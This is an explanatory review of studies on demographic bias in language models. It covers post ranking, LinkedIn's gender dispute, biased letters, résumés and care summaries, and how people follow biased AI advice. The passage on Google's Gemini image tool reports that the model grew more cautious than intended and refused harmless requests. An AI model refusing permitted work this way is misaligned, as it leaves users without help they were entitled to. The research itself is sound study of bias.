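Such a gap can be fair. If a reader asks for news, the people who write about news should get more space. What the reader wants matters here much as the needs of the job do in hiring. But the instruction "Rank these posts" didn't mention news, so the preference for news came from the models. A platform that used this instruction would favour older authors for a reason that neither it nor its readers had chosen.

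### How much of the gap does content explain?

Pagan and colleagues checked how much the posts' content explained the differences between groups. They used a regression to compare the ten posts a model chose from each batch with the 90 it left out. They first estimated how each author trait was related to a post's chance of being chosen, then added the post's topic, length, sentiment and other measured features to the regression.

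Before the researchers added the content features, 78 associations between a model and a group were statistically significant. After they added them, the median coefficient fell by 32.8%, 25 associations were no longer significant, and three changed direction. The penalty for Black authors remained significant only for Claude. The advantage for the oldest authors remained for all three models.

The other two-thirds may come from differences between the posts that the features didn't capture, rather than from bias against the authors themselves. The software that labelled the posts used just 18 topics, so a post about a local school and one about a war might both count as news. The features also didn't include dialect, humour or how well someone argued a point, any of which could differ between groups and affect the ranking. But a penalty that is no longer statistically significant may still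 exist, especially in a group of 86 authors.

The models might also have inferred the authors' race. When the researchers asked them to identify it from a single post, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini mostly refused. Claude was right 79% of the time, no better than answering "white" every time, and it recognised only 17% of Black authors. The models are therefore unlikely to have ranked posts by first identifying the author's race. They could still have reacted to wording that they associate with a group, as in the dialect tests.

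### Likes, followers and stated identity

Platform data mostly widened the gaps. Likes and retweets reflect how earlier rankings placed a post and how much attention readers gave it, so a model that relies on them carries old inequalities into the new ranking. The table shows the median gap across models and instructions, in percentage points, when models were given only the text and when they were given all the information.

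| Author group | Text alone | Text, platform data and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +4.0 | +8.2 |
| Centrist | −5.0 | −9.1 |
| Highest income bracket | +3.7 | +6.8 |
| High-school education | −3.2 | −5.7 |
| Republican | +1.3 | −2.5 |
| Black | −2.1 | −2.4 |

Republicans went from a small advantage to a disadvantage, and older authors lost part of their advantage, so platform data didn't magnify every gap. The effect also depended on the instruction. When the models had to find posts that would provoke debate, content accounted for 72% of the total shift and platform data for 15%. When they had to predict engagement, content accounted for 29% and platform data for 58%.

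The models chose posts from accounts with more followers on average, even when they couldn't see follower counts. When they saw only the text, the chosen posts came from accounts with about 57,000 followers on average, compared with 6,300 for the rest. When they could also see likes and retweets, the average for chosen posts rose to about 116,000. A few very large accounts drive these averages, since the typical author in the sample had only 133 followers. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a language model will, on its own, pick out good posts from small accounts.

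Adding the authors' survey answers changed much less. In hiring tests, by contrast, models often responded strongly to a stated race or gender. Ranking posts may be different from choosing people, but the design could also have hidden an effect. The models received the survey answers only in addition to the platform data, and received all nine at once. No test showed a model a post and told it only that the author was, for example, a Black woman.

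Platforms that exclude race and gender from their rankers prevent one kind of discrimination, but most of the gaps in this experiment were present before the models had that information. LinkedIn's system most closely resembles the version with platform data, because its model receives post text, author information and engagement counts. But LinkedIn also tailors the results to each member, which the experiment didn't do.

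### Does the pattern hold on other platforms?

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers covered Bluesky and Reddit as well as X. In *Polarization by Default* (April 2026), Pagan, Barrie and colleagues gave three models the same six instructions but showed them only the text of posts. The models picked 54,000 of the 540,000 posts they saw, though the paper refers to all 540,000 as selections.

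The models preferred news on all three platforms. With the instruction "Rank these posts", news made up a larger share of the chosen posts than of the full set, by 35 percentage points on X, 16 on Bluesky and 15 on Reddit. The increases on Bluesky and Reddit may be smaller partly because around 80% of the posts there were already about news, which left less room for an increase. The models also preferred more polarising posts on every platform, most strongly on X.

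The results for author groups are less reliable. The researchers had demographic data only for X, where two small language models inferred gender, politics and minority status from the profiles and posts of 279 authors. If the two models disagreed, the researchers recorded the trait as unknown. Minority status was unknown for 48% of the sample.

Left-leaning authors gained about 9 points in this study and right-leaning authors lost about 4, whereas both gained in the November study. The authors' political labels may explain part of the difference. Someone who mostly posts about elections is easier to label than someone with the same views who mostly posts about football. Because the rankers favor political posts, authors with a known leaning would tend to gain at the expense of those without one. That can't explain why right-leaning authors lost, so the choice of authors or the different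 sets of posts probably mattered too.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured men in both studies. Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly favoured women in the April study, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured men in the November study. The preference for news is therefore much better established than any general preference for one gender.

### The LinkedIn dispute

In late 2025, women on LinkedIn began changing the gender on their profiles to male and comparing their reach before and after. Business Report (2025) describes many posts from women who said their visibility grew once they hid their gender or presented themselves as masculine. Many used the hashtag #WearThePants, and some reported up to 700% more impressions for the same posts, according to Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?*. Some women of colour said their visibility fell.

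LinkedIn denied that its feed treated women differently. Sakshi Jain, its head of responsible AI, told *The Washington Post* that changing the gender on a profile doesn't affect how a member's posts appear in search or the feed. According to TechCrunch's *OK, what’s going on with LinkedIn’s algo?*, the company uses demographic data only for testing, such as checking whether posts "from different creators compete on equal footing".

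The women's reports and LinkedIn's denial could both be true. LinkedIn denied directly using demographic data, and the experiment on X posts found that most of the gaps arose without it. The women who changed their gender setting often changed their tone, topics or posting times too. A woman who rewrites her posts in more agentic language gives the ranker different text, so her reach may change even if the ranker ignores gender. Readers may also respond more to a post that seems to come from a man. If they do, the post collects more likes and the ranker shows it to more people, so gender affects its reach indirectly, through readers' responses.

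Chance could also explain the increase, because views vary widely from post to post. Suppose that, through luck alone, the views on a member's posts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of posts getting between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical number. Two posts by the same member would then differ by a factor of eight or more, the equivalent of a 700% increase, about one time in seven. The real variation on LinkedIn may be smaller or larger, but one pair of posts can't establish the cause.

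The women also volunteered for the experiment. A woman is more likely to try it after a bad few weeks, when her reach would probably have partly recovered anyway, and more likely to post about it if her numbers go up. The hashtag itself also attracted readers. The contrary reports from women of colour have the same weaknesses, so they don't show that the feed treats women of colour differently from white women, but they are a good reason to test race and gender together.

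LinkedIn could test the direct effect of gender by taking a large sample of past posts, changing only the author's gender setting, name or pronouns in the data its models receive, and comparing the scores. No member would see the altered posts, so readers' reactions couldn't influence the result.

LinkedIn would need a different test to find effects that work through wording or past engagement. It could show a small share of posts to randomly chosen readers, record how they respond, and then check whether its normal ranking gives men and women similar reach when those readers liked their posts equally well. Just comparing likes under the normal ranking isn't enough, because a post that few people see can't collect many. Outside researchers might be able to examine some of these effects through the data that European law requires large platforms to make available.

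Members could also run a better trial. They would recruit several thousand people, randomly choose who changes the gender setting and when, and have everyone keep to the posts and schedule they had already planned. A comparison group would edit an unimportant part of their profile, in case editing a profile affects reach regardless of what changes. They would publish every result, including those from women whose reach fell.

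LinkedIn already has some of the demographic data it would need. Members can choose to state their race and gender, and in 2020 the company did not infer these traits, according to Fortune (2020). Members who volunteer the information may differ from those who don't, so the results might not apply to all members.

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the company's own framework, which Jain co-wrote, separates equal treatment by an AI system from the broader question of whether a product is equitable. A ranker could meet the equal-treatment standard while women still got less visibility than men for comparable posts. An audit that answered the women's complaint would have to report visibility by gender as well as whether the ranker uses gender.

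## How does bias appear in text that models write about people?

In tests, language models have praised men for leadership and women for warmth, given women less experience in invented résumés, and left women's illnesses out of care summaries. But models differ a great deal, and some treated men and women alike on a task where others didn't. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the evidence is a better guide to how such bias arises than to how common it is now.

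### How to measure bias in a text

The simplest method is to list words for a trait, such as "leader" for agency or "kind" for warmth, and count them in texts about men and women. Researchers often compare the counts with an odds ratio. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, gives an example in which "driven" accounts for 25 of the 500 adjectives in messages for men and 10 of the 600 in messages for women. The odds of a word are its count divided by the count of all the other adjectives, so the odds ratio is

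(25 ÷ 475) ÷ (10 ÷ 590) = 3.1.

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the word is more typical of messages for women. (Islam's own answer is 2.47, but the formula in the paper, which adds 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero, gives 2.9.)

A word list ignores context. Islam's list treats "can" as a hedge, like "might" or "perhaps". As a result, a message that urged women to "lead the charge" and ended "Together, we can power progress" scored as one of the least forceful in its group. In another message, the noun "storms" seems to have been counted as an assertive verb. A list also misses relevant words that its compiler didn't think to include.

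A trained classifier is a smaller model that learns from labelled examples to score whole sentences, for instance on how agentic or positive they are. It can take context into account, but it may also be biased. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested three sentiment classifiers on records that differed only in the person's gender before using any to measure summaries of care records. One scored the male and female versions differently, so Rickman dropped it. The other two passed, but their scores for the summaries were almost uncorrelated (0.09).

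Researchers can also adapt the correspondence audit by giving a model two inputs that differ only in the person's name or gender and applying either kind of measure to the outputs. As with job recommendations, they need to repeat each input to see how much the text varies when the input stays the same. But comparing pairs can't reveal a stereotype that appears in both versions, or show which gender a model assumes when the input doesn't specify one.

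### Letters and targeted messages

*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which ChatGPT wrote 120 reference letters from little more than a name, gender, age and occupation. Agentic words were somewhat more typical of the letters for men (odds ratio 1.18), and communal words of the letters for women (0.91). Words about leadership (1.07) and professionalism (1.00) hardly differed between the two.

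The researchers then gave ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model, matching male and female versions of Wikipedia biographies. The models wrote more than 10,000 usable letters. For the same biography, ChatGPT described a woman as "great to work with" and a man as "a standout in the industry". A classifier found a larger share of agentic sentences in both models' letters for men than in their letters for women.

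Wan and colleagues report this result as t-statistics of 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca, which rule out chance as the explanation for the gap but don't measure its size. If half of each model's letters were for men, both correspond to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is a clear difference, but many letters for women would still be more agentic than the typical letter for a man. The classifier was also trained on examples that ChatGPT wrote, so its scores may partly reflect what ChatGPT produces as agentic language.

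The individual adjectives show a less consistent pattern than the averages. "Warm" and "emotional" were among the ten adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women, but "kind" and "generous" were among the ten for men. Alpaca's list for women included "illustrious" and "remarkable". Picking a few words from such lists can make the bias look stronger or weaker than it is.

Kaplan and colleagues also found more agentic terms in GPT-3.5's recommendation letters for men, according to the review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*. These findings are about models from 2022 and 2023, and newer models may write differently.

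A user who requests a targeted message is asking for some difference between groups, because the message is supposed to suit its reader, whereas a reference letter should describe its subject. A study by Islam had GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 write short messages in favour of either fossil fuels or clean energy. Each message was for men or women in one of four age groups. For 1,320 of the messages, the prompt also gave an American region and a theme, such as patriotism or health.

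Islam measured certainty by comparing words such as "will" and "must" with hedges such as "might":

certainty = (certain words − hedges) ÷ (certain words + hedges).

The score ranges from −1 to 1. A broader persuasion index adds a score for agentic verbs and a small amount for each command. Brackets in the table mark gaps between men and women that could be due to chance.

| Model | Certainty, for women | Certainty, for men | Persuasion index, for women | Persuasion index, for men |
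|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-Large-2.1 | −0.26 | −0.14 | (0.17) | (0.23) |

All three models used more certain language in messages for men. But part of the gap may come from slogans like "together, we can", which aren't hesitant but count as hedged because they contain "can". Messages for women also contained slightly more commands, although the difference was clear only for Mistral. Islam's study didn't test whether the messages persuaded anyone.

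The results for age are weaker. Words about warmth were more typical of messages for people aged 65 and over in all three models, but this comes from a smaller set of 48 messages, with only four per age group from each model. In the larger set, age differences in persuasion varied between models. Islam concludes that adding a region and theme amplified the stereotypes, but the study measured persuasion only in messages with those additions, so it had no messages without them for comparison.

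### What a model invents about a person

If a prompt gives only a name and a job, the model has to make up the other details about the person. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, used ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini, June 2024) to write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. For 34,560 of the résumés, the prompt included one of 16 male or 16 female names, chosen to be similar in popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The other prompts gave no name.

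The women in the named résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. Résumés written without a name or gender fell in between. When ChatGPT chose the applicant's name and gender, the men were again older, by 1.3 years.

These gaps don't reflect the workforce, because US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. They match what Guilbeault and colleagues found online, where women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos. Nine language models also associated women with youth. Guilbeault explains in Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* that writing a résumé draws on many ideas about what a job requires and what makes a good candidate, and that any of these ideas can introduce a stereotype.

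The researchers then had the same model score every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age was worth 0.04 points more to a man than to a woman. Older men therefore got the highest scores, but the effect is small. Over 30 years, the extra advantage for men comes to

30 × 0.04 = 1.2 points out of 100.

Among the youngest applicants, women scored higher than men. The scores don't show how the model would rate a man and a woman with the same record, because it had written different records for them. To test that, the researchers would have needed to swap the names on finished résumés before scoring them.

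The experiment shows how bias in writing could affect a later decision. A woman might give a chatbot a few notes and get back a résumé that makes her sound less experienced than a résumé written for a man from the same notes. If an employer's model then scored the résumé, removing her name wouldn't help, because the description of her work would already be different. She would probably notice a wrong graduation date, but might not notice that her last job sounded more junior than it was. Guilbeault and colleagues didn't test drafts based on real people's notes, so the size of this effect is unknown.

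Models can also add claims to reference letters that the biography they were given doesn't support. Wan and colleagues concluded that these additions made the gender bias worse. In ChatGPT's letters for women, for example, the unsupported sentences were less agentic than the letters as a whole. But the published p-values imply that the same was true of the letters for men. For both models and all three qualities tested (formality, positivity and agency), the unsupported sentences differed from the full letters in the same direction for both genders. These sentences may just contain vaguer praise, regardless of the person's gender.

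### What a summary leaves out

A model can treat people differently in its summaries without inventing anything. Rickman took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London and created a male and a female version of each. Four models summarised both versions at six lengths. The main comparison was between small versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure, but Gemma showed many. The table shows how many times each kind of word appeared in Gemma's summaries. The original records used the health terms equally often for both genders.

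| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects a difference in style. Gemma often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes", while it more often began a man's by describing him. This difference could leave out information. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but the matching summary for a woman mentioned only "health complications". Gemma described another man as having a "complex medical history", but described the woman with the same record as a 78-year-old living alone in a town house.

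Rickman checked whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for men rather than leaving them out for women. Together, the four models tested invented only 18 medical terms in about 1.6 million opportunities, so the differences came mainly from omissions.

Leaving an illness out of a summary makes it sound more positive, so sentiment scores alone would have been misleading here. Both sentiment classifiers rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive, which an auditor could mistake for a bias in women's favour. Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary makes her sound healthier than she is may wait longer or get less help. Rickman didn't test how care workers respond to the summaries, and an in-person assessment should correct some of the errors.

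Llama 3's good result may not carry over to other tasks. Rickman notes that the model showed more gender bias when other researchers tested it using material from Wikipedia.

Summaries can also affect hiring. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) describes a test for a screening process in which an embedding model selects résumés and a language model then summarises them. The test measures whether changing the applicant's group moves a résumé up or down the ranking, and whether the summaries differ systematically between groups.

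In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied the summaries on a much larger scale. They built 1,073 résumés from realistic job histories and standard task descriptions, and paired them with real job advertisements. Each pairing appeared under eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three sentences of fact and one on how well the applicant suited the job. The prompt included an instruction to use neutral references such as "they".

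On average, changing the name had little effect. Summary length differed by less than one word between groups, sentiment was nearly identical, and the facts were mostly stable. The researchers then looked for rare but large changes in the final sentence. They ran every name twice and set a threshold for differences in wording that repeats of the same name exceeded only 5% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini, changing the name exceeded this threshold about as often as repeating it. With the open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-9B and Qwen2.5-32B), changing the name exceeded it more often, and pairs that included a Hispanic or Asian name were often among the most affected.

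A small change in wording can greatly change the classifier's score. Llama described the same applicant for a chief executive's job as having "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. The two sentences scored 0.08 and 0.90 for agency, though most readers would probably see a much smaller difference between them.

To find out whether such changes matter, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score applicants from 1 to 10, using either the original résumés or Gemma's summaries. Suppose an applicant needs a 6 to advance, and three of the eight versions reach it. Eight versions make 28 possible pairs, and the share of pairs with different outcomes is

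3 × 5 ÷ 28 = 54%.

The table gives the average share over 5,000 sets of eight.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Final sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |

When the judges read the original résumés, they consistently scored some racial groups higher than others. When they read only the final sentence, that pattern nearly disappeared, but individual outcomes varied more. An audit that compared group averages would have missed this added variation, just as the callback gap did not reflect the pairs in which GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers for identical candidates.

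However, much of this variation would probably occur without a name change. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name caused an unusually large shift in wording, rerunning the model with the same name did too. Changing the name mostly added a little variation to summaries that already varied between runs.

A recruiter would also normally see the full summary, and outcomes based on it differed about as often as those based on the résumés. In the tenth of cases where the final sentence varied most in agency, however, scores based on the full summary differed by at least two points in 15.2% of sets, compared with 7.2% for the résumés.

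### Neutral defaults and overcorrection

A model can avoid stereotyping men and women by not mentioning gender. To study how this affects stories, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six models the opening of a story in which a talking animal, such as a bear, rabbit or cat, says that it must go somewhere. The prompt didn't reveal the animal's gender. The researchers then classified 23,800 stories by the pronouns used for the animal.

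The table compares the models with 1,327 people who had continued nearly the same story in an earlier survey. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, shows what share of the animals that had a gender were female.

| Writer | "It" or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
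| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Female animals appeared in 513 of the 23,800 stories, and more than half of these animals were cats. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.1, wrote far more male animals than the older GPT-4o and slightly fewer female ones.

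In stories set at a river, the models were about five times less likely than people to write a female animal, and 2.8% of the models' animals were female. Finkley and colleagues give a factor of six, but that isn't a like-for-like comparison, because their survey of people used only the river story. The people were volunteers who found the survey through a data-journalism site, so they may not be typical writers.

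The researchers argue that relying on neutral language can make bias worse by nearly erasing female characters. The table only partly supports this. Neutral stories don't make up for the missing females, and an audit that counted those stories as fair would miss the imbalance in the rest. But OLMo3, the most neutral model, came closest to the human balance when it did give an animal a gender, while GPT-5.1, the least neutral, was one of the most lopsided. The study also doesn't show that developers trained the models to be neutral here, since "it" is an ordinary English word for an animal.

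Another approach is to include a wider range of people by default. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) had three models from 2024 write stories about professionals in 25 occupational groups. They then asked Llama 3.1 why it had included so few white managers, and it generated the explanation that it "might have been attempting to correct this historical imbalance". This is weak evidence of the real cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any result. Dimgba and colleagues analyse the explanations as text and do not assume that they reveal the model's reasoning.

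The clearest case of overcorrection involves an image generator that Google added to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate images, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to depict white people (Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024)). Google suspended the generation of all images of people and published an explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

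Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those set in a particular historical period. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse to create images of any particular group.

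This is the company's own account, and it doesn't describe the tuning or report how often either failure occurred. But its approach is sensible for text as well as images. A model should vary people when the user leaves their identity open, and follow the request when the user or the setting specifies it. For example, it can vary the identity of an unnamed doctor in a story, but its summary of a patient's record has to be accurate.

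Raghavan promised that the feature would be tested extensively before it returned. In August 2024, Google began restoring the ability to generate images of people, starting with paying subscribers and using a newer model, Imagen 3.

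## Do people correct a biased model or follow it?

People who choose between equally good candidates usually follow a biased model's recommendations. People who write with a biased assistant pick up some of its stereotypes, and few notice. But they keep stereotypes of their own when the model's output contradicts them. In nearly all the experiments, researchers made the model biased on purpose, so the results show how people respond to bias but not how much bias they encounter at work.

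Many employers rely on a person to make the final choice, and some laws require it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 figures from Resume Builder, a careers website, that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. Relying on reviewers to overrule biased recommendations works only if they can recognise the bias and have better judgement than the model.

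### Choosing between equal candidates

Wilson and colleagues tested the assumption on 528 people in the United States, recruited online. In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two résumés belonged to white men and two to men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), with race signalled by names and memberships of student and heritage groups. The researchers used earlier ratings of the work histories by 40 other people to make these four candidates about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers threw out any round in which a participant picked him.

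Participants first chose without AI, then did three rounds, in random order, with simulated AI recommendations. The neutral version recommended one man from each group, while the severely biased version recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. For the moderately biased version, the researchers ran the résumés through three embedding models and copied the rate at which the models favoured white candidates, or reversed it.

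Anyone who picked three of the four qualified men had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often white candidates were the majority in the AI's recommendations and in people's choices over 1,526 usable rounds. High-status jobs included nurse practitioner and construction manager, and low-status jobs included housekeeper and usher.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
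|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white men | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favour other men | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only white men | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Only other men | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People showed no clear racial preference when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. They followed the AI slightly less closely only when its bias was severe, and even then they followed it 85% to 91% of the time.

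The 90% figure doesn't mean that white men got 90% of the interviews, because at least one man from the other group always got one too. When the AI recommended only white men for high-status jobs, the selection rates were

white men: (2 × 0.904 + 1 × 0.096) ÷ 2 = 95%

other men: (1 × 0.904 + 2 × 0.096) ÷ 2 = 55%.

The impact ratio is 0.58, and the design didn't allow it to fall below 0.50. With moderate bias towards white men, the ratio is 0.71, which is still below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

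Participants had little reason to disagree with the AI, though, because the four candidates were equally good. They may have used the recommendation as a tie-breaker. Real recruiters also have to choose between near-equals, but the experiment doesn't show that people would accept a clearly weaker candidate because a model recommended them. Participants also saw each kind of bias only once, and one shortlist with two white men at the top could easily be a coincidence.

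Scepticism only partly protected people from the AI's bias. When the AI recommended only non-white men for high-status jobs, participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates than they were without AI. Among participants who said the recommendations weren't important to them, choices shifted by 4 points when severe bias matched the usual stereotypes, with white men recommended for high-status jobs and other men for low-status ones, but by 49 points when the bias reversed those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people find a familiar stereotype easier to spot.

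Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures when, for example, white faces and high-status words share a key. Employers already use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test first shifted choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13%. This helped Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, but it also meant that participants chose fewer Asian candidates for low-status jobs, which hardly benefited those candidates.

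This is weak support for bias training. The order of the tasks changed the pattern across job types by more than chance would explain, but none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was significant. The 13% figure also combines all the rounds, including those with no AI or a neutral one, so it doesn't show that the test made people better at resisting a biased model. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices either.

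### Professionals and people who distrust the model

Wilson and colleagues found that prior hiring experience made no clear difference, but they had recruited the general public. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a biased AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the professionals were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. In an earlier summary, the EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that they "largely ignored AI advice".

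Both statements can be true, since people who ignore most advice will ignore it whether or not it is fair. This is also a problem for human review, because a reviewer who cannot tell good advice from bad can overrule a fair recommendation as easily as a biased one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the professionals' decisions, but their own biases still influenced those decisions.

Some people react against a model's advice. In *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias*, participants were less likely to pick a candidate of foreign race if the AI had recommended them, which the paper suggests was due to an aversion to algorithms. But *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who said they were sceptical of AI could still default to accepting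 its inconsistent recommendations.

Noticing the bias may matter more than general distrust. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, gave 260 people hiring recommendations, some of which showed bias between German and Turkish candidates. About 60% of participants did not notice the bias. Those who did relied on the advice less, according to Wilson and colleagues' account of the study. People who notice may already be more careful or more concerned about discrimination, so pointing out the bias to others might not have the same effect.

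### Writing with a biased assistant

A writer has more chances than a recruiter to reject what a model suggests, because every sentence is a separate decision. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 undergraduates each write a career plan for an imaginary graduate. The graduates' biographies came in male and female versions that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some used Llama-3.3-70B with a neutral prompt, and some used the same model with a hidden prompt that steered male and female graduates towards stereotypical careers.

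A classifier then labelled each sentence as agentic or communal. The table gives the average share of agentic sentences.

| Assistance | Essays about men | Essays about women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 |
| Neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 |
| Biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 |

A gap of 0.242 is about five sentences in a 20-sentence essay. The biased assistant widened the gap by making essays about women less agentic, while essays about men hardly changed. It also raised the share of students' essays that recommended a job matching the stereotype for the person's gender to 71%, compared with 45% without AI and 39% with the neutral assistant.

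The students filtered out only part of the model's bias. When the biased model wrote essays by itself, its gap was 0.343, and 29% of its sentences about women were agentic. That share was 48% in the essays students wrote with the model's help and 63% in the essays students wrote without AI.

These figures come from one model and about 20 essays per cell, and the bias came from a prompt that few real assistants would have. With the neutral prompt, the model's own gap was only 0.019. The experiment therefore shows that students can absorb a strong bias from a model, but it doesn't show that ordinary writing assistants pass one on.

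The neutral assistant had the smallest gap of the three and the lowest share of stereotypical job recommendations. Hossain and colleagues take the low share as a sign that a well-configured model may weaken students' own stereotypes, but the difference between 39% and 45% could be due to chance. The smaller gap is also weak evidence, because most of the reduction came from less agentic essays about men, and that change could be due to chance too. The neutral assistant also leaned toward male-dominated jobs, which about 60% of the essays written with it recommended, whether the graduate was a man or a woman.

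None of the students in either AI group reported anything unusual about the suggestions. That isn't very surprising, because each student wrote about only one person and never saw what the model would have suggested for the other gender. Most people who use a chatbot to write a reference don't see that comparison either.

### Stereotypes that survive a corrected model

If people simply copied a writing assistant's suggestions, fixing the assistant's bias would fix their text. Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, tested whether people do this by having 414 participants write short stories on their phones. Most saw up to three suggestions for the next word, as on an ordinary phone keyboard. For each story, the researchers prompted the model either to follow a stereotype, for example by making a doctor male, or to go against it.

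The table shows the share of characters who were female, calculated from the published ratios. It leaves out stories that never revealed the character's gender.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% |
| Detective | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| President | 6% | 3% | 30% |

Counter-stereotypical suggestions at least tripled the share of women in the stories, but men were still the majority, even though the model had suggested a woman every time. Stereotypical suggestions made no significant difference, probably because people's stories were already so stereotyped that they could hardly become more so. Baumler and Daumé estimate that a model would have to suggest a woman 52% of the time for women to make up 26% of the detectives in the stories, which is their actual share in the United States.

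Story writers resisted counter-stereotypical word suggestions much more than Wilson and colleagues' participants resisted counter-stereotypical hiring recommendations. This may be because a writer already pictures the president as a man when the keyboard suggests "she", whereas the participants in the hiring study had four equal résumés and no favourite. Neither study tested this explanation.

Better wording doesn't necessarily lead to a better outcome for the person described. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026), 672 people used an autocomplete tool while assessing two equally qualified candidates for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John. When the tool suggested words like "confident" and "analytical" for Jennifer, people used more such words about her. They offered her an average salary $356 lower than John's, compared with $984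 lower when the suggestions were neutral. Only the $984 gap was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the suggestions narrowed the gap.

The agentic suggestions didn't clearly change who got the job, either. John remained the favourite, and 44% chose Jennifer after the agentic suggestions, compared with 41% after the neutral ones. The share who would rather work with Jennifer fell from about 67% to 57%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a possible backlash against a woman who seems competent but less warm.

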